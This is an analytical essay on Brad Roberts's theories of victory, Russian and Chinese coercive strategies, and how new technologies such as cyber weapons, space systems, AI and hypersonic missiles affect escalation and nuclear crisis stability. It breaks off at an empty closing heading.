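# Brad Roberts on New Military Technologies, Theories of Victory and the Risk of Escalation

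## Who Brad Roberts is and what he means by a theory of victory

Brad Roberts is an American nuclear strategist who directs the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), a think tank inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. His main argument is that Russia and China have each worked out how to win a regional war against the United States, largely by making the fight look too dangerous to continue, and that the United States and its allies have no comparable set of ideas about how they would win. He calls such a set of ideas a theory of victory. Cyber, space, hypersonic and AI systems matter to his argument because they offer new ways to hurt a distant opponent quickly.

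Roberts worked in Washington research institutes for a quarter of a century before entering government. From 2009 to 2013 he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary responsible for policy on nuclear weapons and missile defense. He also co-directed the policy work on the Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out the purpose of US nuclear weapons. He then went to Stanford and wrote *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2015), where he first set out the idea of rival theories of victory. After he moved to Livermore, he told a Washington audience that the conditions for reducing the role and number of US nuclear weapons did not exist, according to Defense Daily's *Nuclear Posture Review Architect*.

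He took over CGSR in April 2015. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank*, he said he joined partly to rebuild the bridge between technical and policy people. He still held the post in July 2026, when the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026) included him among its speakers. His short monograph *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020) is the fullest statement of his argument. The title uses wargamers' labels, with Red standing for Russia, China and North Korea and Blue for the United States and its allies. CGSR published the monograph, but Roberts writes in it that the views are his own and not those of the laboratory or its sponsors.

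### Some terms

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the likely result look worse than holding back. Extended deterrence applies this to attacks on allies by promising to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise is harder to believe than a promise to defend oneself, because Americans would be risking their own cities for someone else's territory. Much of Roberts's argument depends on that weakness.

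Escalation is an increase in the intensity or geographical scope of a conflict, or the use of new kinds of weapons in it. Bombing an air base after a week of shooting down aircraft is escalation, and so is a first nuclear explosion. The gray zone is conflict between states that does not involve armed hostilities, such as interference in another country's politics.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have no strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to race for new ones, though writers define it differently. Crisis stability is the part that concerns the pressure to strike first during a crisis. In the lecture slides *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Harvard specialist Bunn (2026) lists reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first. Some are classic crisis-stability problems, in which the leader thinks an attack is coming or fears losing the weapons unless he fires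 them. Others have little to do with fear of a first strike. A leader might expect a limited nuclear attack to force the other side to give way, and also expect to deter any devastating reply. Roberts worries most about this coercive kind of first use.

### A failure of ideas

Roberts starts from a warning by the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan panel of twelve that Congress set up to review the Pentagon's 2018 defense strategy. The commissioners wrote in *Providing for the Common Defense* (November 2018) that the United States "might struggle to win, or perhaps lose" a war against China or Russia. In passages that Roberts quotes at length, they described Pentagon leaders who did not agree on what deterrence means in practice and had difficulty explaining how the military would defeat a major power if deterrence failed.

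Roberts sees this as an intellectual failure, writing that the gaps "are not in capabilities. They're in concepts." American planners focused on Iraq, Afghanistan and rogue states in the years after the Cold War, while Russian and Chinese planners studied how Americans fight and rewrote their own doctrine accordingly.

The Commission's text supports about half of this. It called for new operational concepts, meaning detailed accounts of how forces would solve a particular military problem, and warned that more money and equipment would not be enough. But it also blamed the spending cuts that followed the Budget Control Act of 2011 for damage to the size, modernization and readiness of the force, and it asked for better munitions, missile defenses and airlift, as well as a modernized nuclear arsenal. Roberts mentions the budget crisis only briefly. His selective reading affects how much to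 expect from his remedy, because planners with a good theory of victory would know better what to buy but would still have to buy it.

Roberts predicted that the next commission would look for a Blue theory of victory. The successor Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024) unanimously issued another call for urgent action.

### What a theory of victory is

In 2015 Roberts defined a theory of victory, more or less following the dictionary, as a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy. That definition is very broad. *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, a War on the Rocks essay that condenses the monograph, defines the term more precisely as a set of propositions about how and why one side's behavior will, or might, change the other side's behavior in the way the first side wants.

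A theory of victory differs from a strategy in explaining why the plan should work. American war colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends (the outcome wanted), ways (the courses of action) and means (the tools). Planners can fill in all three without writing down why these actions, with these tools, should produce that outcome. Frank Hoffman, a defense scholar whom Roberts quotes, complains that writers on strategy rarely discuss this causal logic. Roberts argues that no one can test the reasoning until it is stated. When examined, it may prove to be a slogan (his example is "peace through strength") or a hope about how the enemy will behave.

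In Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the end was the conquest of the country, the way was a fast invasion, and the means was a much larger army. These fit together on paper because of several beliefs, which Stigler (2025) sets out in *Reason for Victory*: that large militaries usually beat small ones, that a divided Ukraine would not resist effectively, that Russian speakers there would quickly side with Russia, and that years of spending had made the Russian army good. The beliefs about Ukrainians were badly wrong. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, also expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

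"Theory" in this phrase means something close to hypothesis, and a 2024 RAND study that Stigler quotes uses the more modest phrase "causal story." Stigler wants officers to write the causal claim down, look for historical cases that support or contradict it, and ask what rival theory would predict something else. Roberts recommends wargames, exercises and red-teaming, in which colleagues attack a plan from the enemy's point of view, and he wants some of the scrutiny to come from people outside the military. These methods are good at exposing gaps in a plan but are much weaker evidence about what a real enemy would do, because an American playing Putin in a wargame may not reason as he would, and there has never been a full-scale war between nuclear-armed great powers to check the results against.

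Roberts draws his meaning of "victory" from two much older writers. One is Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* and treated war as a continuation of politics. Roberts concludes that victory must be political too. It comes when an enemy leader would rather settle, on terms the other side dictates or at least accepts, than bear further losses and risk. Roberts calls this moment the culminating point, though soldiers more often use the phrase for the point at which an attacking army has run out of strength to go on. Military and political pressure bring the leader there by increasing his losses and forcing decisions, without necessarily destroying his army first. The reasoning is recognizably Clausewitz's, even though Roberts stretches the term "culminating point". Bartholomees (2008), in *Theory of Victory*, cites Clausewitz for the rule that fighting has to stop once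 the effort exceeds the value of the political aim.

Roberts takes from Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese author of *The Art of War*, the idea that conflict is permanent and that the best victory subdues the enemy without fighting, by defeating his strategy. This lets Roberts apply the idea of a theory of victory to crises and the gray zone as well as to war. It also explains why his work on winning wars pays so much attention to convincing the other side not to start one.

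Together, the two borrowed ideas make a theory of victory largely a claim about what one person, such as Putin or Xi, would decide under pressure, which is very hard to check in advance. Roberts thinks Red has such a theory about American presidents and their allies, and that Blue needs one designed to weaken Red's confidence in Red's theory.

### The dispute over the word "victory"

Roberts finds few skeptics of the concept among allied experts but many among Americans. The Pentagon's official dictionary of military terms has no entry for "victory." Some critics think the concept is redundant because it is already part of strategy, and the point about unstated causes is an adequate reply to them. Others object to victory as a goal.

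The most familiar objection is that nobody wins a nuclear war, so the word "victory" means nothing there. This objection reflects a dispute from the end of the 1970s. Colin Gray, then at the Hudson Institute, argued that if deterrence failed, a president would have to choose between surrender and going ahead without a clear strategy. Gray (1979), in *Nuclear Strategy*, argued that the United States had no picture of how such a war should end, and he could not see how anyone would choose targets or weapons without war aims. He went further the next year with Keith Payne. Gray and Payne (1980), in *Victory is Possible*, wanted the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union at a cost that would still allow American recovery. Arms Control Wonk quotes this passage with evident distaste in *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* Whether any theory of victory in nuclear war could be plausible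 was perhaps the key dispute of the period, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. Opponents could cite President Kennedy, who said during the Cuban missile crisis that the fruits of victory in a worldwide nuclear war would be ashes in our mouth.

Roberts asks Gray's question about a different kind of war. He insists that all-out nuclear war "remains indisputably unwinnable in any meaningful sense." His subject is a regional war in which the enemy makes nuclear threats, or perhaps carries out a limited nuclear attack, to make the United States and its allies back down. An enemy who expects this to work already has a nuclear theory of victory, and American reluctance to discuss it will not make that enemy less confident. Roberts values the taboo against using nuclear weapons but thinks it is dangerous to extend the taboo to thinking about them.

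This is a convincing reply to people who want the subject closed, and the contingency is plausible. Bunn notes that in 2022 US agencies put the chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The more serious worry is that a limited nuclear war might not stay limited, in which case the war Roberts wants to be able to win would become the kind he agrees nobody can win. Roberts recognizes this difficulty and says a Blue theory must explain how the United States could answer a limited nuclear attack without setting off uncontrollable escalation. But the objection stands until somebody provides that explanation.

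A second group of critics accept that wars have winners but doubt that trying to win produces a good peace, usually citing the settlement after the First World War. Cian O'Driscoll, a scholar of just war theory, adds that talk of victory encourages escalation because those who set out to win fight harder. Roberts answers that a proper theory of victory has to include the peace, covering both how the war ends and how its conduct shapes what follows. In his view, leaders who ask people to die owe them a just result and a resolution of the issues in dispute.

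That is a reasonable thing to want, but it goes well beyond his own definition. Bartholomees reserves "victory" for success that is nearly total and settles the underlying political questions, and uses "winning" for anything less. By that standard, a leader who stops fighting because the next step looks too risky has given his opponent a win rather than a victory, since he may keep his grievance and try again in ten years. When Roberts discusses whether to punish an aggressor, he also quotes Fred Iklé's point in *Every War Must End* that the more a war costs an enemy, the more committed he becomes to his own terms for peace. If Iklé is right, imposing costs can push the culminating point further away. Roberts does not reconcile the two ideas in that discussion.

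The 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggests that a durable peace may depend on letting the other side save face. Egypt ended the war with one of its armies cut off, but Anwar Sadat could still tell Egyptians that they had won. Bartholomees thinks this is why Sadat could accept the Camp David accord. Roberts's idea of bringing an enemy to settle allows for that kind of ending, though the word "victory" makes this harder to see.

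Another complaint is that victory is unworkable as a guide to action. Roberts collects six versions of it. Political leaders rarely say clearly what they want. An army can win its battles but lose the war, or win the war but lose the peace. A country can lose in the gray zone before any shooting starts. Few conflicts are purely winner-take-all, because opponents usually share some interests, if only in avoiding ruin. And war aims change as enemies, allies and domestic factions bargain over them. In the Korean War, Washington settled on restoring the prewar position, South Korea's leaders wanted to reunify the peninsula, and European governments hinted that they might withdraw their support if the United States adopted reunification as its aim.

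Roberts accepts all six criticisms and turns each into a requirement. A theory of victory must begin with clear political guidance, aim at success in the war as a whole, provide for a durable peace, cover the gray zone, protect interests shared with the enemy, and take account of coalition partners at home and abroad. This is his least satisfying reply. The checklist is useful, but it doesn't show that governments can produce a theory that meets it. Roberts is also not entirely consistent, because he requires the theory of victory to cover the gray zone while conceding that "theory of success" may be the better term there, since the gray zone has no decisive battle.

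Bartholomees raises a further practical problem, which is that victory in war is a matter of opinion. Saddam Hussein's army was defeated in 1991, but he claimed victory because his regime survived. Roberts can partly answer this, because an enemy's decision to stop fighting is observable. But he also says the credibility of American guarantees is at stake, and that depends on what governments in Warsaw or Tokyo conclude afterwards, which might differ from Washington's view of who won.

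Hoffman prefers the phrase "theory of success" for national strategy, and Roberts allows that it suits some purposes. Roberts keeps "victory" because he thinks leaders in Moscow and Beijing see the contest as zero-sum, and because the word has a rhetorical force that leaders need when they ask for sacrifice. Neither reason seems decisive. The valuable part of his argument is the demand for an explicit causal claim, which doesn't depend on the word "victory", and a different label might also spare him some comparisons with Gray and Payne. He also uses "defeat" in a milder sense than the word suggests. He wants to defeat the set of ideas that gives leaders in Moscow and Beijing the confidence to challenge the United States and its allies by force.

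## How Roberts thinks Russia and China plan to win, and the part new weapons play

Roberts admits that no Russian or Chinese document sets out a complete plan for defeating the United States, so he pieces one together from Russian military journals, Chinese officers' textbooks, and years of talks with officials and experts from both countries. The resulting theory is about regional wars close to Russia or China, in which the main prize is the allegiance of America's allies.

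Russian and Chinese planners began studying American warfare in the 1990s, when neither country had the money to match American forces. Roberts says outsiders can't know for certain what they concluded, but some lessons were obvious. The United States needs time to move an army across an ocean. It relies on allied ports and airfields that missiles can reach, and on satellites and computer networks that an enemy can attack. Its public, in his view, wants quick wars with few casualties. All of this favors an opponent who can win before American forces arrive in strength.

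### The four steps in a Baltic crisis

Roberts's generic Red theory has four steps, and Red moves to the next only if the last has not settled the matter. A hypothetical crisis, not taken from Roberts, shows how they work. Suppose protests threaten the government of Belarus, and the Kremlin decides that NATO is behind them and that war is coming. Over a weekend, Russian troops seize the strip of southern Lithuania that separates Belarus from Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast.

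This is a fait accompli, a quick seizure that forces the other side to accept it or start a larger fight. Russia moves missiles and air defenses into the strip so that retaking it looks bloody. It also floods Western media with warnings about the harm that retaking it would do, and tries to make Western leaders more afraid of risk, a technique that Russian writers call reflexive control. If NATO accepts the loss, Russia has gained the land and shown every other American ally that the guarantee failed.

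If the United States decides to take the strip back, Russia tries to separate the allies from one another and from the United States. It might tell Germany that its ports will be safe as long as no American tanks pass through them, then disrupt one port's computers to show that it can carry out the threat. If enough allied governments hesitate, the United States has to choose between fighting alone and not fighting. If it chose not to fight, Russia would keep the strip and also show that it can coerce American allies.

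If the allies instead hold together and American brigades set sail, Russia makes the counterattack more dangerous for them. Its missiles hit a Polish airfield and ships bound for Europe, while other units jam satellites. In extreme circumstances, Russia might use a non-strategic nuclear weapon, the kind built for regional war. Washington must then escalate or stop without regaining the strip. If it stops, governments far from the Baltic will doubt that the United States can still send forces across an ocean against a serious opponent.

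The last step is a limited strike on the American homeland. Russia takes it when the counterattack is working and most of its force in Lithuania could be lost, or when the Kremlin fears for its own survival. The strike could be a cyberattack on the power supply of an east coast port, a few conventional missiles, or a nuclear weapon. The American president then has to decide whether to escalate again, after escalation has already failed once, or to stop while the country is under attack. By this point Russia is seeking a much smaller victory, which Roberts describes as having "taught the United States a lesson" while keeping the ability to fight another day. A leader seems unlikely to start a war for that result, but he might settle for it after three failures.

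Roberts goes furthest beyond his sources at the start of this sequence. Russian military writers mostly discuss wars that NATO begins, by invading Russia, backing an uprising in or near it, or supporting Ukrainian independence. General Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of general staff, describes "active defense" as acting quickly to preempt an enemy, and Roberts tells his readers to think of this as a fait accompli. That may be a good guess about what Russia would do, but a plan to preempt an expected attack is different from a plan to grab land when the chance comes, and Western governments would need to worry about the second much more often.

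The Chinese evidence is similarly open to interpretation. A textbook that Roberts quotes keeps the principle of "not firing the first shot" but distinguishes a first shot in politics from one in tactics. Beijing could apparently treat a political act, such as a Taiwanese declaration of independence, as the first shot and claim to have kept the rule if it then used force.

### Why Red expects Blue to give way

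Roberts traces Red's confidence to three asymmetries, in stake, geography and form of government. The first is the claim that Red cares more about the outcome and will therefore run greater risks. A senior Chinese expert once listed for him what the United States would have at stake in a war with China: its promise to an ally, its standing with other allies and with adversaries, and its belief that it stands for the right thing and does not appease. To China, these look like distant matters of reputation, whereas a war on its border would threaten its sovereignty and the regime's control. In the Baltic case, Moscow would expect Americans to care less about Lithuania than Russians care about a war next door. That comparison leaves out the Lithuanians, whose stake is at least as high as Russia's.

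Geography helps Red because it can attack American forces and allies from its own territory, and the United States has to strike that territory to destroy the launchers. If the United States destroys launchers in Kaliningrad that are firing on its troops, Americans will think the reply proportionate, but Russians will see it as an attack on Russia. That makes Russian threats to hit the American homeland more believable.

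Russian and Chinese experts also tend to think that authoritarian governments have an advantage in war because their leaders can decide quickly, act coherently and disregard public opposition, while democracies are easy to paralyze. This is the weakest of the three claims. Putin decided to invade Ukraine with little interference from anyone, and one result was that he misjudged the Ukrainians.

### Pressure short of nuclear war

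New weapons matter to the theory because Red needs ways to frighten distant governments without starting a nuclear war. Some Russian leaders describe long-range conventional missiles, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites as "pre-nuclear" options. Russia would use them throughout a conflict to keep up psychological pressure, hoping the enemy backs down.

At a Capitol Hill seminar, recorded in the Mitchell Institute's *Proliferation, Deterrence and Strategic Decisions* (2018), Roberts said that Russian planners have a single "strategic weapons set" that includes nuclear weapons, conventional strikes, cyber and space. Americans associate strategic weapons with the highest levels of war, but the Russian set also covers local conflicts, and its mildest uses are reversible. In the Baltic crisis, Russia might jam a communications satellite for an hour as a warning, then destroy it a week later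 if the reinforcements kept coming.

Cyber and space attacks may also let Red coerce leaders without the public seeing it. For example, the German chancellor might learn that Russian hackers briefly controlled part of the electricity grid, and then give some other reason for keeping German troops at home. Because voters never saw the threat, giving in would do the chancellor less political damage.

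Roberts gives no example of hidden coercion working, and the idea fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory. Red wants other allies to see that American guarantees fail, and they can't see that if the coercion is hidden. Secrecy might also help the chancellor stand firm, because no frightened public would be pressing for a deal. The method looks most useful for splitting the allies, when Moscow may only need a few governments to hesitate for a few days.

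Hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can maneuver, hardly figure in Roberts's account of Red's plan. He mentions them mostly as a technology that Americans hope to exploit. He also says little about AI. He expects its use in cyber and space operations to magnify the "perceived benefits" of competing there and to disrupt existing ways of thinking about strategic stability. He adds that the new technologies could interact with nuclear weapons in troublesome ways, but doesn't explain how. The word "perceived" matters because a leader who believes AI has made his cyber forces decisive may act on that belief even if it is false.

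### Hurting the enemy without enraging him

The plan depends on doing the right amount of damage. Russian military experts write of a "prescribed dosage", and in the Mitchell Institute talk Roberts compared it to medicine. A patient wants enough of a drug to treat the problem but not so much that it makes him sicker. Russia likewise wants to use enough force to sober its enemies and scare America's allies away, but not so much that it enrages them and gives them a new reason to fight.

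In practice, Russia would find it very hard to judge how much harm to do. A missile that wrecks cranes in an empty port at night might sober NATO, but the same missile could enrage the alliance if it hit a troopship and killed several hundred Americans. Russia would also have to influence many governments at once, and a strike that frightens Portugal might make Poland more determined. Roberts thinks the task may well be impossible, especially when both sides care about the outcome roughly equally, and he warns that an attempt could end in catastrophe.

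Chinese strategists have a related idea they call war control. Its purpose is to prevent war or, if war becomes inevitable, to limit its spread and intensity while winning "a major victory at minor cost." Commanders subordinate military action to political aims. They choose targets whose loss would be decisive but unlikely to provoke a vengeful counterattack, and political leaders keep control of how the war ends.

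In Roberts's 2020 account, Russia and China differed most over nuclear weapons. Russia had prepared to use them in regional war, whereas China kept its nuclear forces in the background and relied on weapons it thought more usable, especially conventional ballistic missiles, cyberattacks and counter-space weapons. Roberts described China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first as more than political rhetoric.

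The other difference he noticed was that the Chinese textbook recommends compromise and describes many crises as "not 'zero sum'." He had alarming difficulty finding this theme in Russian writing. The textbook's advice is also hard to reconcile with his own claim that leaders in both capitals see their conflict with the United States as essentially zero-sum. Roberts doesn't explain this. Xi may disagree with the textbook, or China may be willing to bargain over a particular crisis but not over the regional order.

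### Winning without a decision

Red's theory of victory in wartime is to repeatedly force Blue to choose between escalating and giving way, but in the gray zone Red tries to make sure that Blue never has to decide whether to defend anything. Roberts compares this to heating water so slowly that the frog in it doesn't notice the danger until it is paralyzed. China, for example, wants to build bases on unoccupied reefs without provoking a joint American and Japanese effort to stop it.

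A gray-zone campaign against Lithuania might consist of years of hacking, propaganda and unexplained damage to cables, with no single incident serious enough for NATO to fight over. Such a campaign creates pressure more through risk than through damage. Western governments usually want to end a crisis quickly, but Roberts thinks Russian and Chinese leaders prefer to prolong one, raising and lowering the tension. Clear Western red lines can help these leaders by showing them how far they can safely go. They may also occasionally cross a line to show resolve.

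If it works, Blue eventually accepts a changed regional order without a war. If it doesn't, the fear and division it has caused should still help Red in the opening days of a war. Roberts has less evidence for this part of the theory. He found relatively little Russian or Chinese writing on the subject and acknowledges that the activity may be opportunistic rather than based on systematic thinking about victory.

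### Wishful thinking and disputed evidence

Roberts concludes that Red's theory contains much wishful thinking. It assumes that Western citizens won't bear costs or risks to defend their interests, that Russian escalation would produce restraint, and that NATO would back down after a limited nuclear attack. He compares this to the miscalculations behind Pearl Harbor, North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, Iraq's seizure of Kuwait and the attacks of September 11. He also cites the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who warned Soviet leaders that Americans are slow to rouse but then use extravagant force.

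These examples only partly support him. Pearl Harbor and September 11 were attacks on the United States itself, so they are relevant mainly to Red's last step. Korea and Kuwait are closer to the Baltic case, but neither aggressor had nuclear weapons. The list also omits Lebanon in 1984 and Somalia in 1994, when American forces left after taking casualties. Red may be wrong about American resolve, but less obviously than Roberts suggests. Even a mistaken theory can start a war if a leader is confident enough in it.

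Specialists disagree about whether Russia would use nuclear weapons early. Some think it has a strategy of "escalate to de-escalate," in which a limited nuclear strike would break NATO's will to continue. Sergey Brezkun, of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences, argued for something like this in 2015. He wanted a demonstrative strike in the first phase of a war, without catastrophic consequences, to show that Russia would use more weapons if the fighting went on. His article is one expert's view, not a war plan. Roberts is more cautious. He thinks the evidence strongly supports a central role for nuclear weapons in Russian planning for regional war, backed by doctrine, modernized weapons and exercises, but can't be used to predict whether Russia would use them, or how soon.

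Each country also probably has more than one view of war. Roberts quotes Oscar Jonsson, a scholar of Russian military thought, who argues that no single view exists in Russia or anywhere else. But a generic Red theory inevitably leaves out disagreements. Roberts describes Red's attacks on arriving American forces as an "anti-access, area denial" strategy, and a few pages later cites the analyst Michael Kofman, who says Russia has no such doctrine. Many of the weapons exist, but Kofman thinks Russia would use them in larger operations to attack and defend, and that keeping Americans out would be a lesser purpose.

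Some of the published sources may also overstate the planners' confidence. Roberts presumes that Russia and China let outsiders read so much of this material partly to impress and so deter them.

### What the war in Ukraine shows about the theory

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the best available test of a theory of victory that depends on winning before the West can respond, though an imperfect one because Ukraine is not a NATO member. Russia failed to seize Ukraine quickly, and Hamel (2026), in *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine*, describes how its attempt to decapitate the Ukrainian state turned into a war of attrition. Russia's theory now depends on outlasting the West. It aims to exhaust Ukraine, fracture Western cohesion and force political recognition of its claims.

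Moscow has had more success in splitting the allies, though the split differs from the one Roberts's model suggests. *A European Theory of Victory* (2026), by the Dutch research institute HCSS, argues that Russia fights on because American support has ended and Moscow expects European support to erode too. In the 2020 theory, frightened allies desert the United States and leave it to fight alone, whereas in Ukraine the United States stopped helping first and left the Europeans to carry on. Russian threats may have contributed, but an American government can also withdraw for its own reasons.

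Russia's nuclear threats probably helped keep NATO troops out of the war, but they didn't stop aid to Ukraine. Russia held nuclear readiness exercises and made veiled and sometimes explicit references to nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) says Putin manipulated uncertainty to deter NATO from supporting Ukraine. President Biden wanted to help Ukraine defend itself but was determined to avoid a war between NATO and Russian forces, and those two aims set the limits of American policy.

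Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in the war, despite serious setbacks. Wieninger (2025), in *China's Nuclear Rise*, writes that the taboo against nuclear use appears to have influenced Russia's decisions. This restraint is evidence against the more alarming claims about early use, but Russia might act differently in a war with NATO, a much stronger opponent.

Roberts still holds the theory. He co-chaired the study group that wrote the United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), and all its members endorsed the text. They think the invasion of Ukraine showed Putin's "propensity to both take risk and miscalculate." They expect Russia to rely more on nuclear weapons while it rebuilds its army, and to create military crises that test NATO's resolve, possibly including incursions into allied territory. They also report that Russian experts are studying the war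 to learn how to make nuclear coercion more effective.

The same group still describes America's adversaries as having "well-developed theories of victory." The failed opening of Russia's invasion of Ukraine makes that description harder to accept. It supports Roberts's charge of wishful thinking but weakens his claim that Russian planners had done their intellectual homework, at least about Ukraine.

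### China's nuclear build-up

The 2020 account is most out of date on China. According to the Pentagon's 2022 assessment, cited in an Atlantic Council issue brief, China's stockpile had roughly doubled to more than 400 warheads and would probably reach 1,500 by 2035 if the pace continued. The New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, not counting those in storage.

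Roberts told The Washington Times (2023) that Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, had asked for new thinking about what this meant for deterrence. CGSR assembled an 18-member study group chaired by Roberts. Its 2023 report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Should Consider Expanding Nuclear Arsenal to Cope with China and Russia*, concluded that a second nuclear peer "compels a broad rethinking of the assumptions of U.S. nuclear policy." The group also acknowledged that nobody could know what further strategic weapons Russian and Chinese leaders would seek. In a talk that June, summarized in NSI's *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer* (2023), Roberts said the United States should prepare in case either country suddenly starts mass-producing nuclear missiles.

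By 2025 his view of Chinese intentions had clearly changed too. The United States Institute of Peace group called China's no-first-use claims "increasingly empty". An Atlantic Council study similarly concludes that China is now more likely to use its nuclear power actively to deter or compel opponents.

China's larger arsenal doesn't prove that it has adopted Russia's approach, because the warhead counts fit several explanations. Wieninger suggests that American spending on missile defense may have encouraged both countries to expand their forces, since a bigger arsenal is harder to block. More warheads could also serve China's older war-control strategy by discouraging American nuclear threats while China fought with conventional missiles, or they could let Beijing make nuclear threats of its own in a war over Taiwan.

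## What Roberts concludes about new technologies, crises and nuclear war

China's growing arsenal is one reason a regional war might turn nuclear, and the spread of non-nuclear technologies such as cyber weapons and AI may be another. In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, Roberts (2021) reviewed what universities and think tanks had written about the danger from these technologies. He expects them to make crises less stable, but thinks they will probably have only a marginal effect on the nuclear threshold, the point at which somebody first uses a nuclear weapon.

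### The 2021 review

Roberts wrote the review as groundwork for a joint project on crisis management and risk reduction with the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Seven CGSR colleagues had compiled a bibliography of English-language work available at the end of 2020, mostly from the United States and Europe. One catalogue he mentions lists nearly 300 publications, so he chose enough works to show the main disputes. He used notes from CGSR workshops where he found nothing in print. Much of the text is short quotations from other authors, which he sorts but does not necessarily endorse.

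He concentrates on cyber, space and AI, and he also wants to capture "multi-domain complexity", the difficulty that arises when land, sea, air, space, cyber and nuclear operations affect one another. He sorts the claims into fourteen possible effects:

- In war, technology might affect how fighting starts, whether leaders preempt, whether they can control the war, whether they use nuclear weapons, whether they can restore deterrence, and how the war ends.
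- In a crisis, it might affect how well leaders read the adversary, consult one another, send signals and combine different kinds of operation.
- In peacetime, it might affect the search for military advantage, the willingness to accept limits, the ability to verify treaties, and alliances.

Authors disagree about nearly all of these. The disputes that matter most for nuclear war concern preemption, the ability to retaliate, control of the fighting, and the incentives to use nuclear weapons.

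### Striking first

A leader preempts by attacking an enemy he thinks is about to attack. The most dangerous kind of preemption is a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can launch them. Roberts quotes Joshua Rovner, who thinks better sensors and weapons make such strikes "more tempting than ever."

Suppose China keeps some of its nuclear missiles on trucks so that an attacker won't know where to aim. American satellites and drones watch the roads, AI software picks out the trucks, and hypersonic missiles reach them before they can move far. In a crisis, an American president might believe he could destroy most of the force. Chinese leaders who feared such an attack might fire first.

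Participants in a 2018 CGSR workshop made the opposing claim that anyone who understands cyber and space operations knows the victim of an attack will find some way to retaliate. Attacking first in space also does little to protect the attacker's own satellites.

An attacker would also face practical obstacles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that it would have to track all the trucks at once, pass their positions to the weapons, and hit them before they moved. Submarines are harder still, because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Cyber sabotage can help, but not reliably. North Korean missiles began failing in 2016 after what looks like a long American campaign against their components and control systems. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a study for HCSS, note that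 the access needed for such sabotage can take years to gain and may never pay off.

The skeptics have the better case, because a counterforce strike has to be almost perfect. If it misses five missiles out of a hundred, the attacker may lose five cities.

### Being able to strike back

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, also quoted in the review, argue that accurate weapons have largely defeated hardened silos and that remote sensing is making nuclear forces harder to hide. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson reply that AI may bring modest improvements but cannot change the basic calculation behind deterrence. Katarzyna Kubiak similarly doesn't expect quantum sensors to make submarines easy to detect in the near future.

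A government that doubts its forces would survive an attack can still act dangerously, even if the doubt is mistaken. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argue that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept the risks of automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

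### Speed and control

Hypersonic missiles could shorten the time a leader has to decide. Roberts quotes Richard Speier and colleagues on what a government might do if it feared losing its leadership to a hypersonic attack. It could let lower-level commanders order a nuclear strike, scatter its weapons, prepare to launch on warning, or plan to preempt. All of these make an accident or a misjudgment more dangerous.

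AI could also shorten decision time by speeding up conventional war, but Horowitz argues that software that recognizes a missile launch sooner would give a president longer to think. It is unclear whether anyone should trust such software, because there have been no large nuclear attacks to train it on and its developers would have to use simulated data. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly showed American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was at fault and reported a malfunction. An officer in his position today might defer to a system that seemed more capable.

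Experiments give some support to this worry. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The participants weren't nuclear officers, who have more training and much more at stake, but the results show why keeping a human in the loop may not be enough.

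Roberts quotes his own 2020 CGSR report for the optimistic side of this dispute. He argued there that combining cyber and space operations with other forces gives the United States more ways to deter, defend and, if necessary, escalate. A government that is good at combining them might control a war better. James Johnson, another author in the review, worries that AI will tempt leaders to act with certainty when they should be cautious. Both could be right, since software may give a president an excellent picture of where the enemy's forces are without making the enemy's intentions any clearer.

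### Shared command systems and non-nuclear options

Nuclear and conventional forces often use the same satellites, radars and communications. James Acton calls the resulting danger entanglement. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might blind an American satellite because it helps intercept conventional missiles. If the satellite also watches for nuclear launches, Washington could take the attack as the first move in a nuclear strike. American attacks on Chinese command systems could cause the same fear in Beijing, even if neither side wanted a nuclear war.

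The opposing claim is that new technology reduces the risk by giving leaders more non-nuclear options. A president who can shut down an enemy's air defenses with a cyberattack, for example, has less need for a nuclear weapon. Roberts lists this claim, but both quotations he places under that heading describe dangers. The closest support comes from a passage he wrote in 2020, where he says that integration reduces reliance on nuclear threats where they may not be credible.

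The two claims are also more closely connected than Roberts's list suggests. Blinding satellites and disrupting command networks are among the most attractive non-nuclear options, but they are also the actions most likely to cause entanglement. If one side takes these actions to avoid using nuclear weapons, the other may think it is about to lose its own nuclear weapons.

### Roberts's verdict

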